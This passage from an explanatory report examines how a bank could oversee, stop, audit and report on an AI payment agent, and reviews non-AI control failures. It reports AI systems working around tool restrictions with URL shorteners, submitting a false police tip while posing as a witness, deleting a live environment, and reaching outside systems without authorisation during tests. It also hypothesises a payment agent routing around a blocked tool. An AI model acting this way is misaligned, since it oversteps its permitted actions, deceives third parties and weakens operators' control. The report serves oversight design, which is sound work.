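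Fink similarly argues that civil servants are set up for failure when they formally answer for AI-assisted decisions but lack the time or understanding to influence them. She also thinks people are not very good at checking whether an algorithm's output is accurate, and warns against weakening other safeguards just because a person is involved.

Watching a reliable system can be as difficult as approving its actions. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, cites the Sriwijaya Air crash in 2021. The automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots, used to a system that worked, did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover. An employee who has watched a payments dashboard for months without an alarm may be just as slow to react.

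Planted-error tests and workload limits answer part of this objection because they provide evidence of what the bank could reasonably expect of a reviewer. Suppose the agent refers 24 wrong payments a day and the team catches 85% of them. The six reviewers would miss 3.6 a day, or about one each every other working day, while performing exactly as well as the tests predicted. One miss is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Dallow knew the rate and accepted it, so she should explain why it was good enough. If the error came through in a busy hour when Nolan had 60 seconds per case, the staffing of that shift also helps explain the miss.

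The evidence can also count against a reviewer. If Nolan approved a payment in three seconds on a quiet afternoon, with the correct and incorrect account numbers side by side, the bank has reason to ask her about it. Elish's argument does not excuse people who had real control and failed to use it.

But tests cannot stop a firm from blaming its staff. A manager might ignore a poor test result, or use a good one from March to blame a reviewer who missed the same type of error in November. Tests also reveal little about whether reviewers would catch errors that nobody thought to plant. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that human oversight can fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control and that the law should avoid making reviewers scapegoats. The bank can reduce this risk by stating in writing, before an incident, that whoever approved the process is responsible for misses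 within the tested rate. It should also let reviewers refuse new cases once they reach their workload limit, and record the queue size with every decision.

If reviewers still catch only a small share of errors after the bank improves the screen, the training and the workload, the bank should stop counting their approval as a control. Dallow would then have to rely on a holding period and independent software checks, or withdraw the agent's permission to send payments to new accounts.

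## Stopping an agent and keeping the service running

Dallow's estimate of the bank's possible losses assumed that staff could notice a fault and stop the agent within 12 minutes. Whether they can depends on which control they use, whether they have permission to use it, and whether it actually stops payments. Stopping the agent also leaves its work undone. Customers still expect their payments, and the bank has four hours before the disruption exceeds its impact tolerance.

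### Five ways to stop an agent

A stop control is any means of halting an agent. The invented bank has at least five. The timings here are estimates that the bank would have to confirm in a drill.

| Stop control | How soon it works | What it reaches | What it can leave half done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent's credentials | Seconds, or whenever its current access token expires | Everything the agent does under those credentials | Jobs with several steps, such as a saved bank code whose payment never left |
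| Pause a queue | Seconds | New work or outgoing payments, depending on the queue | Payments the agent has already picked up, or repaired payments that have not left |
| Block one tool | Seconds | One kind of action | Any job that needs the tool |
| Cut limits | Seconds to minutes | Payments above the new limit, or the speed of all of them | Large payments wait, while small wrong ones still leave |
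| Switch off the model | Seconds at the bank's own gateway, longer if the supplier has to act | Every agent that uses the model | Whatever the agent was doing, though instructions it has already sent still run |

Withdrawing an agent's credentials can take longer to stop it than staff expect. An agent usually exchanges its credentials for an access token that lasts a set time. If the payment system checks only that the token is genuine and unexpired, a token with 20 minutes left will keep working for 20 minutes after staff withdraw the credentials. The bank can issue tokens that last a minute or two, or have the payment system check that the credentials are still valid before it releases each payment.

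Pausing the queue of rejected payments stops new work from reaching the agent, but the agent continues working on the payments it already has. Freezing the release queue, where repaired payments wait during a holding period, stops the money from leaving the bank, whatever the agent does next.

Blocking one tool disturbs the service least, but the agent may look for another way to reach its goal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models using URL-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in that report "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. A payment agent that loses the release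 function might set up the payment as a standing order, if its credentials allow that. The bank should test each block while the agent is still trying to finish a task.

Switching off the model doesn't recall instructions that are already in the payment system. The software that runs the agent may also retry every few minutes, or switch to a backup model set up for reliability.

If a fault could affect any payment, the bank could freeze the release queue first, then withdraw the agent's credentials, then pause the incoming queue. The first step stops money from moving, which gives staff time for the other two. Staff should keep the agent's memory and settings intact, because investigators will need them.

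### Finishing or reversing interrupted work

Once payments have stopped leaving, staff have to sort the ones the agent was working on.

| State of the payment | What to do |
|---|---|
| The agent had not started | Send it to a clerk or a fallback system |
| Repaired but not released | Discard the repair and start again from the customer's order |
| Released, with no confirmation | Ask the payment network what happened, and do not send it again yet |
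| Confirmed | Check the account, and ask the receiving bank to return the money if it is wrong |

An unconfirmed payment is the most dangerous kind, because it may have arrived even though the bank has no reply. If a clerk assumes it failed and sends another £4,000, the customer may pay twice.

Software can prevent most duplicate payments by giving each order a number, called an idempotency key, that the payment system will accept only once. If a second instruction arrives with the same number, the system returns the result of the first instead of paying again. The trace number that the bank assigns to each order can serve as the key under three conditions. Clerks and fallback systems have to reuse the original number, since a new one makes the second payment look like a separate order. The system has to check and store the number in a single step, or two instructions arriving together could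 both be paid. It also has to keep each number for longer than any likely interruption.

The bank sometimes needs to pay twice on one order because the first payment went to the wrong recipient. A person should approve each replacement payment individually, under a new number that links to the old one.

Staff should also look for changes that remain after the payments, such as saved codes, altered settings, scheduled tasks, entries in the agent's memory and permissions it gave to other agents.

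### Reconciling the records before a restart

The bank needs to reconcile the customers' orders, the payment system's list of releases, and the confirmations from the payment network. This means comparing these independent records of the same events until they agree or somebody can explain the difference. The agent's own log can help explain a difference, but it shouldn't be enough on its own to resolve it.

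The FCA's guidance *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) gives an example of a reconciliation that fails to catch an error. An analyst uploads an incorrect payment configuration file, and the firm misdirects payments for a considerable number of customers. The same file causes the end-of-day reconciliation to miss the mismatched transactions. The firm reverses the transactions by hand, which further delays customers' access to their money. At the invented bank, a reconciliation that takes account details from the agent's corrected codes would have the same weakness, because both sides of the comparison would contain the error.

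Counting the payments is a quick way to check whether any have gone missing since the agent was stopped. The number waiting when it stopped, plus the number that have arrived since, minus the number released or returned to customers, should equal the number waiting now. If the expected total is 1,020 and the queue holds 1,014, six payments have disappeared or left by a route that nobody is watching.

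Before restarting the agent, the bank can run it on copies of waiting payments and compare its repairs with those made by clerks. The bank can then release payments at a low rate and raise the rate in stages. Dallow should decide whether to restart the agent, or name someone other than Perrin to decide, because Perrin will be under pressure to clear the queue.

### How a stop can breach the impact tolerance

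While the agent is off, 1,200 payments arrive each hour. If the six reviewers do its work at two minutes per payment, together they clear 180 an hour.

**Backlog = (arrivals per hour − payments cleared per hour) × hours**

The backlog grows by 1,020 payments an hour and reaches 4,080, worth about £16.3 million, at the four-hour limit. By stopping the fault, the bank has breached its impact tolerance, because its team clears only 15% of the payments, too few to keep the service running.

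Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes two minutes per payment, which is the time reviewers have to check a repair the agent has already prepared. Repairing a payment from scratch takes longer. At five minutes each, the team clears 72 payments an hour and the backlog reaches 4,512.

The bank also has less than four hours to find help. If clerks take the oldest payments first and nothing else changes, any payment that arrives more than about 42 minutes after the stop will wait longer than the four-hour limit. If staff don't ask for help until the third hour, they will have thousands of payments to catch up on as well as the new ones.

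Restarting the agent doesn't clear the backlog immediately. Suppose software caps the agent at 30 payments a minute. If new payments take up 20 of those, 10 are left for the backlog, so 4,080 waiting payments would take almost seven hours. Removing the cap would clear them faster, but the bank would then have no limit on the agent's speed just after a serious fault.

### A fallback, reserve staff or a partial stop

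The bank could keep a simpler automated system ready that makes only fixed corrections, such as removing spaces. If those corrections are enough for 720 of the 1,200 payments each hour, people have to handle the other 480. The backlog then grows by 300 an hour, so after four hours it is 1,200 payments instead of 4,080.

The fallback should not depend on anything likely to have caused the fault, such as the agent's model or its directory of bank codes. Breeden asked in her Sintra speech whether key firms should have "completely separate fail-over capabilities", although she had cyberattacks in mind. Buying a second agent from another supplier may not provide this separation. The DFSA paper warns that suppliers who look independent may all depend on one underlying AI model, cloud platform or login system. It adds that defensive actions which protect one institution can worsen disruption when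 many institutions take them at once. For example, if ten banks stop the same supplier's agent on the same day, they may all need the same contractors at once.

Trained reserve staff can deal with payments that need judgement. If each payment takes two minutes, the fallback reduces the number of extra people the bank would need from 34 to ten. At five minutes a payment, it reduces the number from 94 to 34. Reserve staff could come from the complaints or fraud teams, but they need working logins. They also need recent practice, because someone who last repaired a payment two years ago may add errors faster than they reduce the queue.

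A partial stop lets the agent continue work that the fault doesn't affect. If the code directory is wrong, the bank could block the agent from changing digits but let it keep removing spaces, with a software check that nothing else has changed. This arrangement would handle 720 payments an hour, the same as the fallback, and staff could put it in place within seconds. A partial stop is especially attractive when only one payment in 20 is wrong, because a full stop would then delay 19 good payments for each bad one it prevents.

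A partial stop requires somebody to diagnose the fault correctly in its first few minutes. If they miss that the cause is the model or an attacker, the bank leaves a compromised agent running. A full stop with a separate fallback is safer when the cause is unknown, so the bank should build the fallback even if it expects to use partial stops more often.

Clerks should also handle urgent payments first. A four-hour delay to a house purchase can do far more harm than the same delay to a routine invoice. The software that sorts the queue must be able to identify urgent payments without the agent's help.

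### Running a stop drill

The bank can hold a drill on a full copy of the payment system, with the same settings as the real one and simulated payments arriving at 20 a minute. The test team introduces a fault without telling the staff on duty, who use their ordinary screens and phones. This is what the record might contain:

| Time | Event | Who had authority to stop the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent starts sending payments to wrong accounts | Perrin and Dallow, neither of whom knew |
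| 10:14 | An alarm reaches the employee monitoring the agent, who confirms the pattern | Not the employee |
| 10:16 | The employee calls Tom Perrin, who is in a meeting and doesn't answer | Perrin |
| 10:20 | The employee calls Perrin's deputy | Not the deputy, who may change the agent's settings but not stop it |
| 10:25 | The deputy reaches Ruth Dallow, who orders the stop | Dallow |
| 10:26 | An engineer withdraws the agent's credentials | The engineer, on Dallow's order |
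| 10:31 | The agent's last access token expires and payments cease | |
| 10:45 | A scheduled job restarts the agent, which cannot log in | |

The drill took 31 minutes instead of the 12 that Dallow had assumed, which raises the exposure from 240 payments to 620, worth £2.48 million. Thirty-one minutes is plausible, since the American broker Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop faulty trading software in 2012.

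The 15-minute hold is also too short for a 31-minute response, because 320 payments worth £1.28 million would still leave the bank. To stay within Dallow's £200,000 limit, the bank would need a hold of at least 28.5 minutes or a faster response.

Detection took 14 minutes, the decision 11, and the withdrawal of access six. The decision is the easiest part to shorten. Dallow could let the employee on duty freeze the release queue for up to 15 minutes without asking anyone. A false alarm would delay about 300 payments and use 6% of the four-hour tolerance, a small disruption in return for stopping payments almost as soon as the alarm sounds. The employee also needs to know that nobody will blame them for a reasonable false alarm.

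The drill should continue after the payments stop, because someone still has to start the fallback, call in the reserves, measure how fast the backlog grows, reconcile the records and restart the agent. The drill's record should include anything that kept running when it should have stopped, such as the scheduled job at 10:45. That job did no harm, but it would have restarted a faulty agent if the engineer had paused a queue instead of withdrawing the credentials.

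A copy may differ from the real system in ways nobody knows about, so the bank should also stop the live agent at a quiet time at least once a year. Under the FCA guidance, a controlled interruption that goes to plan is not an operational incident. It becomes reportable if the bank can't restore the service as expected and the disruption meets a reporting threshold.

One drill provides only one measurement, so the bank should repeat it at night, at the end of the month and while Perrin is on holiday. It should base its estimate of exposure on the slowest plausible result rather than the average.

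### The AWS outage and the false police tip

Two incidents involving technology companies illustrate problems with authority and detection. Neither happened inside a bank.

In December 2025, a system used by customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted for 13 hours. According to The Standard's summary of a *Financial Times* report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that the newspaper's sources were four people familiar with the matter. A senior Amazon employee told the newspaper that there had been two such outages and, in a remark quoted by The Stack, called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

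Amazon rejects much of this account. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. Amazon says the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. It says no customers contacted it about the interruption, and it calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

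The accounts differ less about authority. Employees cited in the *Financial Times* article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as their operators, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Stack notes that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

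As Amazon rightly says, a person with the same role could have deleted the same system. But the person would have had to choose to do it, whereas an agent can choose a destructive step that its operator never considered. Whatever the cause is called, a bank in this position would have to explain why the credentials allowed so much and why one person's permission was enough. Amazon did not say in its statement when anyone noticed the deletion or could have stopped it, so the statement provides little evidence about detection. Stopping the agent after it deleted the system but before it recreated it would have left customers with neither version.

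Anthropic's October report shows how long an unwanted action can go unnoticed. The company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip, posing as someone who might have information. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but according to the report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they "did not rule out form submissions". Lists of forbidden actions usually have gaps like this, so a list of permitted actions is safer, provided software enforces it.

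According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Of the 81 days between the submission and the notification, Anthropic took 72 to detect the tip and nine to report it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, and Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases in its report minimal. The police had also been unaware of the tip, so the limited harm was not the result of Anthropic catching it in time.

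Anthropic first shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It later turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A research company can suspend its tests for weeks, but a bank that cut off every agent in the same way would soon face a backlog of unrepaired payments.

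### Rebuilding what happened

Suppose the fault in the drill had been real. The bank could investigate in this order:

1. **Preserve the records.** Suspend deletion, tell suppliers to do the same, and copy the agent's memory, settings and model version before anyone repairs it. Investigators should work from the copies.
2. **Rebuild the timeline.** Combine the payment system's records, the action records, phone logs and messages from other banks. Check each system's clock, since a two-minute difference can make an approval appear to follow the payment.
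3. **Mark each point at which someone could have acted.** Record who it was, what they could see, whether they had authority and time, and whether a control would have worked.
4. **Report.** Send regulators what the bank knows by each deadline, and correct it later if necessary.

The third step often changes the account of the incident. Suppose another bank returned one of the wrong payments at 10:06, but the message went to a mailbox that nobody read until the afternoon. Someone could have known about the fault eight minutes before the alarm. The bank that made the payment should record 10:06 as a missed opportunity, and should ask why it routed the message to an unwatched mailbox before asking who failed to read it. Investigators should also separate what people could see at the time from what they learned later. At 10:14, the employee on duty had seen the problem but lacked the power to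 stop it, and Dallow, who could have stopped it, was unaware of it.

A bank can easily search too few records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and found three incidents. In August it discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. They contained no other case as serious.

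A bank should use network and access records to choose which agents to investigate, rather than rely on staff's beliefs about what each agent could reach, because those beliefs may be part of what went wrong.

### When the bank has to report

In the EU, DORA requires firms to report major technology incidents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. A firm must send an initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the initial notification, even if nothing has changed, and the firm must update it once normal service returns. The final report is due within a month of the latest intermediate report.

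Suppose the invented bank's EU subsidiary becomes aware of a fault at 10:14 on Monday. If it classifies the incident as major at 13:00, the initial notification is due by 17:00 that day. If it waits until 09:00 on Tuesday to classify it, the notification is due by 10:14 on Tuesday, because the 24-hour limit comes first. If it takes more than 24 hours to classify the incident as major, it has four hours from that point. Some firms can wait until noon on the next working day when a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, but banks can't do this for the initial notification or the intermediate report.

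The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England have finished a joint set of rules for the UK. The FCA published them on 18 March 2026, and they take effect on 18 March 2027, according to its *PS26/2* (2026). Until then, the older requirements apply. Payment service providers have their own reporting regime, and firms have a general duty to tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know.

| | EU, now | UK, from 18 March 2027 |
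|---|---|---|
| First report | Four hours from classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours from becoming aware of it | As soon as practicable, and within 24 hours of deciding that it meets a threshold; payment service providers have four hours from first detection |
| Updates | Within 72 hours of the first report, and when normal service returns | After each significant change, for banks and other firms that file enhanced reports |
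| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | 30 working days after resolution, or 60 at most in exceptional circumstances, for the same firms |

TLT explains that the UK's 24-hour limit starts when the firm decides that an incident meets a threshold, not when it detects it. The four-hour limit for payment service providers carries over from their current rules. The invented bank provides payment services, so it should plan for the four-hour limit. If it detected the fault at 10:14, its first report would be due by 14:14.

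The thresholds concern risks of intolerable harm to consumers, the soundness of firms, or market stability and confidence. They contain no fixed amounts, but in one example in the FCA guidance, a payment firm reports a failed software change that affected more than £5 million of transactions. At the invented bank, the 620 wrong payments total £2.48 million, but the backlog from stopping the agent would pass £5 million in about 74 minutes. The stop could therefore make the incident reportable even if the fault alone did not. Under the guidance, linked events count as one incident, so the bank would report the fault and the backlog together. The FCA also expects a firm to report before it breaches an impact tolerance.

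If the agent sent personal details to strangers, the bank may have to report that separately. Morgan Lewis' *Looking Ahead* (2026) notes that the new UK regime works alongside data protection law.

By the final report, a bank must state the root cause, what share of its impact tolerance the incident used, the lessons it identified, and a date for completing each remedy. The FCA's form has no field for who was watching the agent or who could have stopped it, so the bank will have to establish both from its own timeline.

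## Deciding whether a governance gap exists

The timeline of a bad payment will usually include people who could have acted and did not. Someone then has to decide whether this was a governance gap or an error that sound controls failed to catch. Knowing that the payment went wrong makes every earlier decision look worse, so it helps to ask the same questions in the same order about good and bad payments, and to assign the review to someone from risk or audit who did not build or run the controls.

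### Five questions in order

1. **Did a rule or the firm's own policy require oversight of this action?** The tester should use the version in force on the day. UK firms' general duty to control their affairs responsibly can cover an agent without naming it. If nothing required oversight, there is no governance gap. The firm may still have an accountability gap, and a good reason to change its policy.
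2. **Did the firm design a suitable control?** Suppose everyone had followed the procedure exactly. Would they have prevented the error, or caught it in time?
3. **Did the control operate?** It has to have run on this action, as designed. The answer can be yes, no or unknown.
4. **Does the evidence survive?** An outsider who has only the records should be able to reach the same answers.
5. **Did a named person answer for it?** That person must have held the duty at the time and known about it.

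The tester should go through the whole list even after finding a gap, because one payment can expose several. The only exception is that if the firm never had a particular control, the tester should skip the question of whether it operated.

| Gap | What the tester can show | Example at the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The firm had no control, or had one that could not have worked even if everyone followed it | A 15-minute hold, when a drill showed that stopping payments takes 31 minutes |
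| Operation | A suitable control did not run, or staff did not carry it out | The queue releases a payment that a reviewer refused |
| Evidence | Nobody can establish from the records whether the control ran | The bank lost an hour of approval records |
| Ownership | No named person had the duty to answer for the control or its result | The inventory names a manager who left in June |

A firm could try to avoid gaps by writing a policy that requires very little. The question about design limits this, because the tester also judges whether the control suits the risk. Breaking an internal policy does not automatically breach the regulator's rules, so a finding should state which the firm failed to meet.

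The tester should ask who owns the combined result as well as who owns each control, since every agent can have an owner while nobody is accountable for what the agents do together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues' taxonomy of failures also includes permissions that are each valid but together allow a chain of actions nobody authorised.

### Design and operating effectiveness

Auditors have long assessed a control's design separately from its operation. They consider the design effective if the control would prevent or detect the errors that matter when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. They consider the operation effective if the control worked that way in practice over the period they are examining.

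Design and operation need different tests. An auditor can examine design by following one payment from the customer's order to the confirmation, asking at each step what could go wrong and what would catch it. Examining operation requires many payments, because a control that worked once may have failed the next day. Design comes first, since there is little point in counting how often staff performed a check that could not have found the error. For example, if the review screen doesn't display the account number, approval of all 500 payments in a sample is no evidence that anyone checked the account.

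The remedies also differ. A firm has to rebuild a badly designed control, but if staff did not carry out the control, the firm may need to provide training, supervision or more people. Training reviewers will probably not prevent the same error from recurring if the control's design caused it.

Some cases are hard to classify. If Asha Nolan approves a payment in two seconds because 40 more are waiting, she has not carried out the check, but someone else decided how many reviewers to employ. A workable rule is to call the failure a design gap if a competent person could not have performed the control under the conditions the firm provided. The planted-error tests can help apply this rule because they compare the same reviewers with and without time pressure.

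### Why the outcome does not settle the question

Reviewers who catch 85% of wrong payments, the rate Dallow accepted after the planted-error tests, will miss some even when every control works as designed. A customer may also read out the wrong account number over the phone, and the bank can then carry out its check properly and still send the money to a stranger. A bad payment is a reason to ask the five questions, but none of them can be answered from the payment alone.

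An unusually high number of missed bad payments is stronger evidence. If the agent refers 24 bad payments for review in a day, reviewers who catch 85% should miss three or four. If they miss 12, something has probably changed, because chance alone would produce that many misses or more on fewer than one day in 10,000.

A good outcome does not prove that there was no gap, either. If the approval system fails for an hour and the agent makes no mistakes, every customer gets the right payment, but the bank still has an operation gap for that hour. Firms tend to miss gaps like this because nobody complains. The tester should therefore examine some ordinary payments as well as the ones that caused trouble. For the question about design, the firm could also give a mixture of cases to a second tester who does not know which went wrong.

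UK enforcement policy also protects senior managers from being judged in hindsight. Under *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, the FCA expects a senior manager to have taken the steps a competent manager would have taken at that time, in that person's position and in all the circumstances.

### Who has to prove what

Under the duty of responsibility, the regulator would have to prove both the bank's breach and Dallow's own failure. The statute makes these separate conditions (*Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*), and the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) confirms that the regulator's burden of proof covers both. A manager is also not bound by findings in a case to which they were not a party, so even if the bank settled with the regulator and accepted a fine, Dallow could still argue that the bank had broken no rule.

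The burden of proof can decide a case. The FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, took action against John Pottage, the former chief executive of a large financial institution, for failing to overhaul his firm's systems and controls promptly. The Upper Tribunal overturned the decision, according to Comsure's *Senior management responsibility*. A passage in a Citibank publication reports the tribunal's conclusion that the authority had not shown that his conduct fell below a reasonable standard, and that he had taken reasonable steps as problems arose. The case predates the present regime, but the FCA still uses almost the same wording for the standard in conduct cases.

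The bank is in a weaker position over its records. A general rule in the FCA's sourcebook on systems and controls requires firms to keep orderly records, sufficient for the regulator to monitor their compliance. The regulator can treat insufficient records as a breach without proving that the oversight itself failed. The rule does not list reviewers' screens or approval times, so the bank could dispute whether a particular missing record matters. But it would struggle to defend a system that left supervisors unable to tell whether anyone had approved payments to new accounts.

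The missing file could therefore leave a regulator able to prove a case against Dallow's bank but not against her. It may not protect her, though, because the FCA looks at minutes, emails and telephone recordings as well as formal documents to establish what a manager's role really was. If those records contain no reports to her about the agent and no questions from her about it, they may help prove that she was not monitoring it.

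### Should undocumented oversight count as no oversight?

There is a good case for a strict rule. The firm decides what to record, so it should bear the consequences when it records too little. Anyone can claim after an incident to have checked a payment, and even an honest reviewer may misremember. A lenient rule would also reward firms for keeping poor records, because detailed logs can reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Other people also need the record to do their jobs. Risk staff, for example, can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

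But a strict rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. Nolan may have phoned the customer and forgotten to write it down, in which case the telephone log would show the call. If the bank concludes that she did nothing, it may discipline someone who did her job, and may hire more reviewers when it needs a better form. The rule can also encourage staff to produce documents instead of paying attention. The default text "Details verified" shows that they can fill every field without checking anything.

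The strict rule makes sense when a firm is deciding what it can rely on. Dallow should not count a check as a control, or use it to justify a higher payment limit, if she can't show that it happens. But the rule is a poor way to judge what a particular person did on a particular day. In that case, the tester should look for other evidence. If there is none, the tester should record an evidence gap and leave the question of whether the check operated as "unknown".

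A missing record sometimes suggests that no review took place. If the review system automatically logs every case it displays, and it logged the payments just before and after the one in question, then most likely nobody opened that case. But if every entry for that hour is missing, the system probably failed, and the missing entry isn't evidence of what the reviewer did.

### What 59 clean records can support

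When a check needs a person's judgement, auditors usually have time for only a sample. They often want to be 95% confident that a control fails less than 5% of the time, and the smallest random sample that can support this is 59 records with no failures.

If the control fails 5% of the time, each randomly chosen record has a 0.95 chance of being clean. The chance that all of them are clean is:

**0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048**

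A control that fails at least 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of producing 59 clean records. With 58 records the chance is 5.1%, just above the 5% target. To support a failure rate below 1%, the tester needs 299 clean records.

A control that passes this test could still leave many payments unchecked. The invented bank sends about 500 payments a day to accounts new to the customer, so a failure rate just under 5% would mean almost 25 unchecked payments a day. A fairly good control can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1%, there is about a 45% chance of at least one failure among the 59.

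When that happens, testers are often tempted to check a few more records. A sample of 93 with one failure supports the same conclusion as a sample of 59 with none, but only if the tester chose 93 at the start. A tester who finds one failure in 59 records and then none in another 34 has given the control two chances to pass. A control that fails 5% of the time would pass this procedure about 7.5% of the time instead of 4.8%.

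The tester must draw the sample from the payment system's list of released payments. A sample drawn from the file of approvals cannot include payments released without approval, so the tester will find none, however many there are.

### When failures cluster

Oversight failures often cluster, for example after a model update or while a key person is on holiday. If the tester draws the 59 records at random from the whole year, the result still applies to the year's average, but an average below 5% can include some very bad days. The review of new accounts could fail completely on 12 of 250 working days, letting through 6,000 payments worth £24 million, and the yearly failure rate would be only 4.8%. A random sample of 59 also has a 79% chance of including no records from a given day.

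Testers make the problem worse when they save time by taking all their records from a few days. Suppose the control fails completely on one day in 20. A tester who picks three days at random and examines 20 payments from each has 60 records but about an 86% chance of missing every failure, because for this kind of fault the sample is closer to three observations than to 60.

Difficult cases the bank adds deliberately, such as payments made just after a model update, need a separate result because mixing them with the ordinary sample would distort the average. A clean sample from before an update also cannot support any claim about the weeks after it.

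### Knight Capital in 2012

Three cases from regulators' own notices illustrate how the questions work on real failures. None of them involved an AI agent.

Knight Capital was an American broker whose automated router, SMARS, divided customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician installing new software missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that made this code stop when an order was complete, without retesting the code. On 1 August 2012, a signal meant to activate the new software activated the old code instead on that server. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight ultimately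 lost over $460 million.

**Required?** Yes. The SEC's market access rule required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders.

Knight had not designed a control to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or one to automatically enforce the $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. Staff watched positions on a screen that did not display the limits or raise an alarm.

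**Did the control operate?** Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. The SEC found that Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and that staff generally did not review them. Nobody had the job of reading them, so this too was mainly a design gap rather than carelessness.

Knight Capital's written description of its controls was incomplete and partly inaccurate. The SEC treated this as a violation separate from the weak controls. It also found that the flawed description had made Knight's own reviews worse, because staff first had to work out what was missing from it.

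**Was there an owner?** The chief executive had signed the annual certificate that the rule required. Because of a drafting error, it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied. During the incident, technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old code on those servers too.

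The year before, when the rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. The most useful detail for an auditor is that they tested whether the controls worked without asking what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the rule.

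### Citigroup in May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell shares worth $58 million. As the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains, the trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, creating a basket of orders worth $444 billion. A window appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that traders were able to override.

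Automatic blocks stopped $255 billion of the orders, and a trading algorithm began to sell the rest in small pieces. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A rule required systems that prevented erroneous orders, so the next step is to examine how the firm's controls were designed. The London desk had no automatic block on the total value of a basket. The New York desk had had one since 2013, and the FCA found that the same control in London would have prevented the incident. The FCA also criticised the design of the warning window.

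There were also operational gaps. The desk that normally watched for such problems had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the warnings appeared, because of scheduled leave. The covering desk escalated none of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out all but eight of them, and that team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. During the early pandemic, staff had loosened a control that suspended trading in a share after a sharp price movement, and nobody had reviewed it in the two years since.

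Ownership is less clear, because the covering desk's duty rested on what the FCA called "a general understanding" and the desk did not ordinarily monitor suspended orders from internal desks. The FCA made no separate finding about this, but a tester using the five questions should ask to see the handover in writing. The evidence was adequate, since the FCA could reconstruct the morning almost to the second from the firm's records.

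The trader's actions show that human approval can miss an error. The trader checked the value of the basket, but because a data feed was missing, the field displayed minus 58 million, which was close enough to the expected figure. A final window then gave the total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". A log of those clicks would have been good evidence that a person approved the trade twice, even though neither approval caught the error.

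The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33.9 million.

### TSB's migration in 2018

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its systems to a new platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and branches had problems too. TSB did not fully restore normal service until December 2018. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) records 225,492 complaints and £32.7 million in redress.

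TSB had an operation gap, because it designed a suitable control but did not carry it out in full. It had planned to test its two data centres running together, an arrangement meant to let one keep services going if the other failed. In the weeks before the migration, it accepted its supplier's proposal to test only one data centre. The FCA considers it likely that the full test would have found a fault that later cut customers off.

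The governance gap was also an evidence gap. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022), staff took the decision informally, outside TSB's governance procedures, and did not document or escalate it. They regarded it as a technical matter and did not recognise the risk. Writing the decision down might not have changed their minds, but it would have given someone else the chance to object. TSB did produce extensive documentation elsewhere, including a 972-page memo recommending the migration.

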